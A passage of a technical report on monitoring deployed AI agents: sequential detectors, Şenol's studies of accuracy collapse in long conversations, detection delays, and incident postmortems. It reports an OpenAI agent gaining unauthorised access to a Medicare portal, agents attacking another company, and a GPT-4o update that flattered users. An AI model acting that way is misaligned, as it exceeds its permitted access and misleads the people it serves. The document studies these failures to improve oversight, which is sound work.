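As *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, classical sequential tests require a stopping rule fixed in advance, and these newer tests don't.

One way to build such a test is to place a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 10% and the shop fears it has risen to 20%. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each audited decision, it multiplies the stake by 0.2/0.1 = 2 if the decision is wrong and by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 if it is right. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the error rate is still 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and triggering a false alarm.

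If the error rate has risen to 20%, the stake reaches 20 after about 67 audited decisions on average. If the rate has risen only to 15%, this takes nearly 800, because the shop has bet on the wrong size of change. Johari and colleagues avoid this by spreading the stake over many possible sizes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses past observations to decide how to bet. Its method is meant for free text, where classic detectors are impractical because they require a known distribution of normal outputs.

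The guarantee can require more data. Johari and colleagues applied their sequential test to over 40,000 experiments from a commercial platform. It sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as a fixed-sample test designed for the true effect size. When the fixed test's designer had misjudged that size by 30% or 50%, the sequential test usually finished much sooner. The three researchers had all worked for or advised Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software, but their comparison includes the case where their test did worse.

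Long healthy periods are a bigger problem for monitoring because they shrink the stake. After 100 decisions at the normal error rate, it has typically fallen to 0.025, and the shop would then need about 150 decisions at the 20% error rate to reach 20, instead of 67. CUSUM, in its general form, fixes this by tracking the logarithm of the stake and resetting it to zero, a stake of 1, whenever it falls below zero. With these resets, however, CUSUM is certain to give a false alarm eventually. An always-valid test is therefore better for a time-limited question, such as whether a new version is worse than the old one, and CUSUM is better for an agent that stays in service for years.

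### A test of scores that need no correct answers

All these detectors need a score that gets worse when the agent does. An operator who lacks correct answers for live requests might check whether repeated answers agree or whether the reasoning contradicts itself. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether such scores give warning when a model loses accuracy during a conversation.

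Şenol's first study used 48 mathematical word problems. Each was split into four to nine pieces of information, and the user revealed one piece per turn. The model saw either the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, or only the user's messages. The number of problems solved at the last turn was:

| Model | User's messages only | With the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
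| Llama-4 Scout | 46 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

The losses for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B are statistically significant after correction for testing three models, but the loss for Llama-4 Scout isn't. Mistral-7B's last reply was often another request for information, although the conversation already contained all of it. Keeping the replies also makes the text longer, so their content may not be the only cause of the losses.

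The problems had at most nine turns, so Şenol built a second test with 100 turns per conversation. The user reports events that change a budget, an inventory, a set of laboratory containers or a project schedule, and asks one question each turn. For example, the user might report that a warehouse received 40 crates and then ask how many it holds. A program tracks the true state and computes the exact answer. Şenol ran 30 conversations with each of three models, adjusting the difficulty to each.

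The control condition removed the transcript. Before each turn, the model received a short summary of the current state, written by the program and therefore always correct. Average accuracy was:

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
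| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The collapse also occurred in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions can't explain it. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

The summary shortens the text, removes the model's replies and supplies the correct state. The experiment shows that the summary prevents the collapse, but not which of these three changes matters. A summary that the model writes itself would probably help less, since it could contain the model's mistakes. The refund agent can get a similar benefit by rereading the order record just before it pays, if the record is current.

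### Consistently wrong

Şenol computed three scores that don't need the correct answer. Consistency is the share of pairs of repeated answers that agree. Coherence is one minus the average probability that a step of the reasoning contradicts the next, as estimated by a language model trained to recognise contradictions. Stability is the similarity of the repeated explanations, measured with BERTScore. For GPT-4o-mini with the full history, they moved like this:

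| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. Consistency eventually fell, but long after the model had lost most of its accuracy.

An error in the transcript can produce this pattern. Suppose a warehouse holds 60 crates and receives 40, but the model answers that it now has 120. Then 10 crates leave, and the model is asked three times how many remain. Each time, it takes the 120 from the transcript, subtracts 10 and answers 110, when the correct answer is 90. The three answers agree, no step contradicts another, and the explanations are almost identical.

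Agreement measures only how concentrated the answers are. If a model is right 60% of the time and all its mistakes differ, two answers agree with probability 0.36. If the transcript leads it to the same wrong number every time, its answers always agree. Accuracy in the late turns was 0.08, so both answers could be correct in at most 8% of pairs. Since 64% of pairs agreed, at least seven out of eight agreements were on a wrong answer.

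An alarm for a fall in stability would therefore never go off. The operator could set one for any change in stability, but a rise can also mean that a healthy agent has settled into a routine.

In the word problems, too, Şenol detected no association between any of the three scores and failure at the last turn after controlling for the model, the turn, the information revealed and the length of the text. The correlations were between −0.05 and 0.02. Consistency was available for only 29 of the 48 problems, so a weak association could have gone unnoticed.

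### Detectors that didn't transfer

Şenol then fed the scores to CUSUM, EWMA, ADWIN and two similar detectors. No score met the criteria for an early warning, which were to set off an alarm before accuracy did, maintain its false-alarm rate on conversations without a planned change, and do both in more than one model.

With the full history, the detectors had no healthy period to learn from, because accuracy began to fall in the first turns, even in the conversations that were supposed to define normal behaviour. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms to 5%. The other scores detected at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

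The conversations with a state summary were a fairer test, since accuracy there changed mainly when Şenol made the questions harder or easier. He developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on accuracy detected the change in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence reacted in 11 of the Llama conversations and 16 of the Gemma ones. But when the difficulty never changed, it still reacted in 6 of 12 conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

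Part of the failure came from the setup. The monitor averaged 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't alarm before turn 40, and the first planned change came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on single turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline and thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini. It detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes when applied to accuracy, depending on the model. But on the 12 unchanged conversations, it gave no false alarms for GPT-4o-mini and three for Llama-3 70B. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more false alarms in 12 conversations would happen only 2% of the time. The same detector found 5 to 8 of the 18 changes when applied to coherence. When both alarms went off, the coherence alarm typically came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm for Llama-3 70B and 10 turns after it for Gemma 3 12B.

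A likely reason is that a threshold depends on how much a score varies when nothing is wrong, and this differs between models. An operator who switches models should therefore set the thresholds again.

A bug can also stop a detector from ever raising an alarm. Şenol's version of ADWIN never raised one because the code left out part of the formula for its threshold. Correcting the formula didn't change the conclusions, but an operator with the same bug would see no alarms, just as they would if the agent were healthy. It is worth testing a detector by adding an artificial drop to a recorded stream of scores, which would reveal the bug.

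### The smallest drop that a conversation can reveal

A single conversation may also be too short to show a change, even if the operator learns whether every answer is right. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that is detectable within one conversation.

A window of W turns from each of m conversations gives n = mW answers, which we assume are independent. If accuracy falls from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub> = p<sub>0</sub> − δ, the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result changes from σ<sub>0</sub> = √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) to σ<sub>1</sub> = √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)). Averaging n results divides the standard deviation by √n.

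While nothing is wrong, the window average should fall below the alarm threshold c only 5% of the time. For a normal distribution, this puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below p<sub>0</sub>:

c = p<sub>0</sub> − 1.645 σ<sub>0</sub>/√n

After the fall, the average should be below c at least 80% of the time. The threshold then has to be at least 0.842 standard deviations above p<sub>1</sub>:

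c ≥ p<sub>1</sub> + 0.842 σ<sub>1</sub>/√n

Substituting the first expression for c and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (1.645 σ<sub>0</sub> + 0.842 σ<sub>1</sub>) / √(mW)

With an initial accuracy of 0.8 and a window of 20 turns, σ<sub>0</sub> is 0.4. For one conversation, a drop of 0.24 satisfies the formula, because accuracy falls to 0.56, σ<sub>1</sub> is 0.50, and the right-hand side is (0.66 + 0.42)/4.47 = 0.24. This normal approximation is slightly too low, and an exact calculation with whole numbers of correct answers gives about 0.27.

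This covers a single look. A monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100 looks 67 times. One way to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% is to allow each look only 5%/67, or 0.07%. The factor 1.645 then becomes 3.18, and the smallest detectable drop for one conversation rises to 0.38. That is somewhat too strict, because successive windows share 19 of their 20 turns and so rarely give separate false alarms. But if answers within a conversation tend to be right or wrong together, the detectable drop gets larger again. Şenol also simulated the detectors he had used:

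| Conversations pooled | Formula, one look | Formula, 67 looks | Simulated detectors, 80% detection within 33 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | About 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The planned changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3, so a detector that watches one conversation would usually miss them, however good the score it monitors. The collapse under full history, about 0.5, was large enough to detect, but it happened before a detector could establish a baseline. Neither problem explains why stability moved in the wrong direction, and more data would not correct that.

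### What pooling gains and what it hides

An operator needs four times as many conversations to detect a drop half as large, because the detectable drop is proportional to 1/√m. In the conversations with state summaries, a CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of planned change in both Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. But its false-alarm rate is almost unknown, because there were only two unchanged groups per model, and one of the four set off an alarm. At 95% confidence, even two groups without an alarm would be compatible with a true rate as high as 78%. Şenol would need 59 unchanged groups without an alarm to show that the rate is at most 5%.

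Pooling hides a fault that affects few conversations, just as overall accuracy hides a fault in a small cohort. If accuracy in one of 18 conversations falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the pooled average falls by only 0.04, which is less than the smallest drop the formula can detect with 18 conversations. The shop therefore still needs checks on single runs.

Errors shared across conversations also reduce the benefit. For example, if the order tool is slow for an hour, all the conversations in that hour may go wrong. Eighteen conversations contain only as much information as about seven independent ones if results from different conversations at the same turn have a correlation of just 0.1.

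How the operator groups results also affects which faults the alarm detects. Şenol pooled by turn number, which reveals faults that grow as conversations get longer. Pooling by calendar day will miss those faults if every day has the same mix of short and long conversations, but it will detect a bad update that suddenly affects all conversations.

### Limits of the experiments and signals still to test

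The models in both studies are old or small by late 2026 standards, partly because Şenol needed questions that each model would sometimes get wrong. A newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, was too accurate even on the hardest ones. Stronger models may keep track of a state for much longer, and the studies don't show when they would fail. The tasks are also arithmetic and record-keeping with exact answers, unlike most customer service. In the 100-turn study, only GPT-4o-mini had a complete set of repeated answers, so the rise in stability from 0.94 to 0.98 comes from one model. Stability also rose for Llama-4 Scout when Şenol replayed the word problems and switched from user messages alone to the full history.

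Şenol didn't test semantic entropy or token entropy. To compute semantic entropy, an operator samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero when all answers mean the same thing and grows as they scatter. Semantic entropy would probably miss the warehouse error too, because all three answers were 110 and would form a single group. It might do better when a model is guessing. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. It requires word probabilities, which Şenol's experiments didn't collect.

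Asking the question again without the history looks more promising, because an old mistake in the transcript can't influence the new answer. In the word problems, exactly one of the two versions was correct in 39 of 144 cases, and in 34 of those it was the version without the model's replies. Şenol tested only a related signal, whether the version without replies was ready to answer while the other still asked for more information. This signal predicted the same gap at the last turn with an AUC of 0.63, and mostly reflected a delay that had already begun. The obvious next experiment is to compare the answers themselves. For the refund agent, this would mean a second model call before each payment, with only the customer's messages and the current order record. If the two calls disagree about which order to refund, the shop can send the case to a person.

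## How evaluation cycles delay detection

The CUSUM calculations assumed that the shop learns every evening how many of that day's refund decisions were wrong. In practice the verdicts arrive later, and a team that evaluates weekly waits even longer to look at them. Both waits add to the detection delay, the time from when a fault starts to when its operator recognises it.

### Where the days go

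Suppose, as before, that the shop audits 100 decisions a day, 10 of them are normally wrong, and a fault raises this to 13. Now the auditors need three days to establish the right answer for each decision. The shop totals the errors from Monday to Sunday and investigates after two consecutive weeks with at least 84 errors each. A week without the fault averages 70 errors, with a standard deviation of about 8.

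The fault starts on a Thursday at noon:

| Period | Days | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday noon to Sunday night, week 1 | 3.5 | Half the week was healthy, so the total is about 80, below the limit |
| Week 2 | 7 | The total is about 91, the first breach |
| Week 3 | 7 | The total is about 91, the second breach |
| Monday to Wednesday, week 4 | 3 | The auditors finish the last decisions of week 3 |
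| Total | 20.5 | |

At 10,000 refund requests a week, the agent has made almost 900 additional wrong decisions by the time the shop's rule confirms the fault. In general,

delay = (W − s) + nW + L

where W is the length of the window, s is how much of it had passed when the fault began, n is the number of further windows the rule needs, and L is the label delay. The label delay counts only once, because the labels for week 2 arrive while week 3 is still running.

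The 20.5-day delay applies when every total is near its average. By chance, the total for a fully faulty week stays below 84 about one time in five, which resets the count of consecutive breaches. The average delay for faults that begin at this point in the week is therefore about 23 days.

The table leaves out two other waits. One is the time until the sample contains an affected case. The audit samples a case of this fault on its first day, but it would take 100 days on average to sample one of a fault that affects one request in 10,000. The other is the investigation after the alarm, in which somebody reads traces and decides whether the agent is at fault. If the investigation takes two days, the detection delay is 22.5 days.

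Labels can take much longer than three days. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, quotes one engineer whose feedback always came at least two weeks late and others whose delays varied unpredictably. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm for a drop in a classifier's precision. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, lagged by several steps when they were a week late, and never went off when they were a month late. The last result was almost inevitable, because a month was 18 steps and the simulation ended after 20.

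Monitoring without labels avoids the wait for labels, but the evaluation cycle can still delay detection. Solozobov describes PRODEM, a system for card fraud that predicts a decline in performance from other measurements. It works in monthly steps, so its operator may still wait weeks for the month to end.

### What each shortcut costs

Each of these rules uses the same audit, with labels three days late. The daily rules count from the first full day of the fault:

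| Rule | Time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 84 errors a week, two weeks in a row | 9 years | 23 days |
| 84 errors a week, once | 5 months | 12 days |
| 15 errors a day, two days in a row | 200 days | 16 days |
| 15 errors a day, once | 2 weeks | 6 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 10.5 | 200 days | 10 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 15.2 | 1,000 days | 14 days |

Alerting after one weekly breach instead of two halves the delay but makes false alarms about 20 times as frequent. This is probably a good trade, since few shops need to limit false alarms to one every nine years. Alerting after a single daily breach is the fastest option, but it gives the shop a false alarm every two weeks.

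CUSUM detects the fault six days sooner than the rule that requires two bad days in a row, with the same false-alarm rate. The consecutive-day rule restarts its count after a day with 14 errors, just as it would after a day with none, whereas CUSUM counts those 14 errors as evidence of a fault.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, advises against requiring a breach to last for a set time before the alarm goes off. Under such a rule, the alarm takes as long to go off for a complete outage as for a slight one, and a brief recovery resets the timer. Under the shop's two-week rule, an agent that gets every refund wrong from Thursday noon continues for 13.5 days before the alarm goes off. A separate limit on errors in a single day would stop it as soon as the first labels arrive.

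A judge model could remove the three-day wait for labels, but its mistakes make the fault harder to detect. With the judge that flags 80% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, flags on 100 decisions a day rise from 12.5 to about 14.8 when the fault begins. This shift is smaller than the one in the human labels, and there is more noise. With the CUSUM retuned to one false alarm in 200 days, detection takes about 13 days, longer than with the slower human labels. If the judge scores 400 decisions a day, detection takes about five days. The speedup therefore comes mainly from the larger sample that the judge's low cost makes possible, and only if the judge's error rates hold steady.

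### How long faults stay silent in practice

Few operators publish how long their faults went unnoticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports this for a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs himself, which has about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, he documented 22 silent failures that lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Detection took 10 to 100 times as long as repair. A person reading the agent's output discovered about 70% of the failures, while most of the system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks continued to pass.

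Wu included only failures that had escaped the automatic checks, so the figures can't show how often such checks succeed. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing too, and these may have lasted longest.

The 60-day failure concerned backups to an external disk. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks, so part of the 60 days was spent investigating after the first sign of trouble. The operating system had been denying both the backup and his diagnostic programs access, so the diagnostics returned empty results, which his software recorded as normal.

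For the same kind of system, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that inspects the agent's output every morning at 06:30. This schedule limits the detection delay to 24 hours, but only for faults the observer can recognise. In 12 days of live use, the observer flagged nothing and people found no silent failures within its scope, so there is no measured delay to compare with Wu's.

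### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three bugs in the servers that run its Claude models. The bugs affected the models' replies in general, including in Claude Code.

| Fault | Onset | First complaints | Recognition | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Early August | Investigation from late August | Fix on 4 September, complete by 18 September |
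| Corrupted output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | No separate date; complaints spiked on 29 August | By 29 August for Opus 4.1, 2 September for the misconfiguration | Opus by 28 August, Sonnet 4 on 2 September |
| Compiler bug in Haiku 3.5, probably also Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | No separate date; Anthropic noticed the Opus 3 reports after 4 September | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September |

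The routing error sent some short requests to servers configured for very long texts, at first affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The shop's audit would have been slow to detect a fault this small. Even if every affected request led to a wrong decision, daily errors would rise only from 10 to about 10.7, and the CUSUM with threshold 10.5 would take about 58 days on average to raise an alarm. With 10,000 labelled decisions a day, a retuned CUSUM would take about two days.

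On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. As a result, some people got poor replies all day while others noticed nothing, and user reports contradicted each other.

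The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user might see a Thai word in an English reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of an Anthropic status report from 29 August, dates the trouble with Opus 4.1 from the evening of 25 August to the early morning of 28 August. Willison (2025) puts the duration at 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the misconfiguration, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days. Anthropic had apparently fixed one model without recognising the same fault in the other.

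The compiler bug affected the step that picks the next token from the most probable candidates, where a fast approximate method sometimes lost the best candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem, but Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

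Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. It says these missed the faults partly because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Under the formula for per-step reliability, a high repair rate can keep the success rate on test tasks steady while the agent makes more mistakes at each step. Users can still notice those mistakes in the wording or the code.

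Privacy rules lengthened the investigation. Engineers have limited access to conversations that users haven't reported as feedback, so they often couldn't read the failures they were trying to reproduce. They also had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change.

Complaints about the routing error began within days of its onset, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation for about three weeks. The shop could run a CUSUM on its complaint counts, as on any other stream of scores. If the shop also recorded the model and server behind each complaint, a spike confined to one server group would suggest a routing error.

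Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This shortens the wait for affected cases to appear in the tests, provided the test requests take the same routes as customers' requests. Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations to address noise and better debugging tools to shorten investigations. IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), another status report, describes a fault in November 2025 that degraded a small fraction of the model's outputs for less than 20 hours. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic noticed the fault, so we can't tell whether the new evaluations helped.

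### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The faults that Anthropic acknowledged the following spring came from changes to the product and left the underlying models as they were:

| Fault | Onset | First complaints | Recognition | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | Soon after | Investigation of complaints from early March; no date for the decision to reverse | 7 April |
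| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | No separate date | After more than a week of investigation | 10 April |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 April | No separate date | When broader evaluations showed a 3% drop | 20 April |

The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, the reasoning bug 15 and the length limit four. Because each affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Some complaints may have had another cause, since the change in behaviour recorded in the Laurenzo audit began in February.

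Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company deliberately chose to make the change. InfoQ's statement that internal evaluations and staff use caught none of the three problems is therefore too strong for the effort setting. Anthropic then added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed with the default. The delay came from a decision about what users would prefer, which test scores couldn't determine.

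The reasoning bug is a better example of a fault that tests miss. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once to reduce costs. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

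This bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which a short test run never creates. Staff also used versions of the product that contained other experiments. A change in how the software displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

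Measuring how often the servers reused stored text from earlier requests might have revealed the problem sooner. Deleting old reasoning changed the text at the start of each request, so the servers couldn't reuse the stored version. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An operator who compared reuse in resumed sessions with reuse in uninterrupted ones would probably have seen a sharp difference within days, without having to judge any answers.

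The length limit was a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, at most 100 in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of this size is hard to detect in a small test. If 3% means three percentage points and the agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, detecting the drop four times out of five takes about 2,300 independent runs of each version, according to the formula for a detectable drop, adapted to compare two versions. Running the same tasks with both prompts can reduce that number. Using a broader set of evaluations also makes it more likely that at least one score will fall by chance. That explanation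 is less likely here because two models showed the same result, and reverting a line of the prompt does little harm even if the alarm is false.

Anthropic found these problems because users reported them. A refund agent has fewer people observing its work. One user in InfoQ's report points out that people who work directly with the agent notice a drop in quality at once, while in an automated pipeline it goes unnoticed until several tasks later.

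### A GPT-4o update with good test results

In April 2025, OpenAI overruled a warning and released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had generally done well on the company's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

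Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company weighed these vague doubts against positive numbers and chose to launch.

The two kinds of positive evidence were less independent than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also lists among the measures it uses in A/B tests. A model trained on user approval will tend to score well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. Adding more users to the A/B test would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

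The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Recognising the problem took about three days, compared with three weeks or more for the routing error, probably because the change reached ordinary ChatGPT users all at once and was easy to see in the replies. OpenAI now intends to let doubts of this kind block a release even when the measurements look good.

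### The Medicare portal

A fault can also go unnoticed because nobody searches the existing records for it. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges the access and apologises for its handling of the incident.

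Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI began the review because of the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents attacked another company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems hadn't detected the access either, so without the review it might have stayed unknown for longer.

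OpenAI waited another 29 days before it emailed the responsible agency's public tip address. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and staff found it 35.5 hours later, during their "daily sweep" on Friday afternoon. Even with daily checks, a message can go unread for more than a day if it has to wait for the next sweep.

### Sudden faults and gradual drift

Nearly all of these faults began with a release or a configuration change on a known day, so Anthropic could calculate how long they lasted. Reverting the change also tested the explanation, since the symptoms should disappear if the change had caused them.

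Gradual drift offers neither advantage. Suppose the refund agent's daily errors rise by one every ten days, starting at the beginning of a week. The average weekly total exceeds the limit of 84 in week 4 and again in week 5. With the label delay, the shop confirms the decline after 38 days, when the agent is making almost 14 errors a day. The deployment log has no entry that explains the alarm, and the shop can't say exactly when a decline this slow became a fault.

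The nearest documented case concerns Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. After users reported that it had got worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large cause of a consistent decline. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features such as the compression of long histories. This is evidence that behaviour can shift without one decisive release, but the report does not give a rate of decline or a detection delay.

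*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a first-hand account by the developer johnzfitch, traces a sudden fault in Codex to a security change that shipped on 1 October 2025. OpenAI published its investigation on 31 October, but the fault remained until johnzfitch reported its cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. It is unclear how many of the original complaints the fault explains.

Gradual drift may be more common than the few published cases suggest. Companies can write a clear postmortem about a bug with a known date and fix, but a slow decline may never trigger an alarm or lead to a conclusion worth publishing. The detection delays measured so far come from faults that someone eventually traced to a change, so they give little guidance on how long an operator would take to notice a decline with no identifiable start.

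## A production framework: seven failure modes and five measures

Pandey proposes shortening such delays by scoring live traffic continuously instead of once per evaluation cycle. His May 2026 preprint describes seven ways deployed systems fail and rates the standard metrics on each. It then presents the Production Agentic Evaluation Framework (PAEF), a set of five measures with open-source code.

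### Seven failure modes

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Pandey's example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | An early mistake spreads through later steps that each look right | A pipeline picks a near-duplicate client record and applies its risk rules to the wrong profile |
| Silent tool degradation | A tool returns old or incomplete data in the correct format | A profile service times out, default values replace its data, and wrong approvals rise in one cohort |
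| Output collapse | Outputs narrow to a few types that score well | A recommender shows ever more similar items while clicks hold steady |
| Inconsistent entry points | The same request gets different decisions through different channels | A question about a user's access rights gets one answer through the website and another through the API |
| Wrong explanation | The decision is right but the stated reason is not | A risk model correctly flags suspicious behaviour, and its explanation blames geography |
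| Shortcuts under load | The system meets its time limit by skipping work | A service with 100 to 150 milliseconds per decision drops data lookups when it is busy |
| Proxy goal | The system improves a measured number at the expense of the real aim | A ranking system gains clicks while users' trust and retention fall |

The examples come from systems that handled about a billion events a day, but Pandey gives few figures for them. He says the recommender's collapse took one to two weeks to detect because nobody was monitoring the variety of its output. The ranking system's decline took several weeks to detect, partly because the signals that revealed it, such as retention, belonged to different teams.

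A similar but better documented failure than silent tool degradation occurred in Wu's personal assistant. A logging bug stored an error page in the cache that supplied the agent's material. The agent turned the page into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine digest.

Pandey calls the seven modes unique to agentic systems in production, but the recommender, the ranking system and the risk model only score items and don't choose their next step from the last result. This difference affects how to interpret the measures, because a drop in output variety is a bad sign in a recommender but can be normal in a refund agent.

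### What the standard metrics detect

Besides the text and classification metrics, Pandey rates two benchmarks. AgentBench tests agents in eight environments, such as an operating system and a web shop. MT-Bench has GPT-4 grade conversations of several turns. "Partly" means that the metric may detect the failure under certain conditions or after a long lag:

| Failure mode | ROUGE | BERTScore | Accuracy/AUC | AgentBench | MT-Bench |
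|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Silent tool degradation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Output collapse | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inconsistent entry points | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Wrong explanation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shortcuts under load | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Proxy goal | No | No | No | No | No |

Pandey concludes that standard metrics miss four modes entirely and catch the other three only after several evaluation cycles. The claim about those three is stronger than the table supports, because "partly" in the table can also mean that the metrics detect a failure without a lag in some conditions.

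Pandey based the ratings on argument and didn't run ROUGE, BERTScore, AgentBench or MT-Bench on any of the faults. Many of the entries are true by definition. For example, AgentBench supplies its own working tools, so it can't observe the shop's order tool. These entries are a fair warning to anyone who treats a benchmark as a monitor, but they don't help an operator choose between monitors.

The table also leaves out the strongest competitor, existing software that compares distributions with a baseline. Pandey mentions this software but sets it aside because agents produce free text and sequences of decisions. However, his test of output collapse counts outputs by category, and a baseline comparison works well on such counts. If an agent that used 20 categories equally starts to use only eight of them, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.27, about 18 times the value for the refund agent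 that skips its policy lookup.

### Four simulations

Pandey says PAEF detects all seven failure modes, but he ran experiments on only four. He generated the traces himself, including the confidence of each step, the status of each tool call and the accuracy figures. His limitations section contradicts his description of the set-up by saying that all experiments use public benchmark datasets. Accuracy stays nearly flat because he set it that way. The experiments illustrate what a blind spot would look like on an operator's screen, but they can't show how often real faults leave accuracy unchanged.

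Tests with planted faults also overstate how well a detector works when it looks for exactly what the experimenter planted. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector found all 50 planted failures in agents that read technical datasheets. The paper attributes the perfect score to the experiment's design, because the planted faults withheld the tools that the detector checks for. The detector would miss a run that used the right tools on the wrong document. The same caution applies to PAEF, since each simulation varies the quantity that the corresponding measure counts.

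### Confidence passed from step to step

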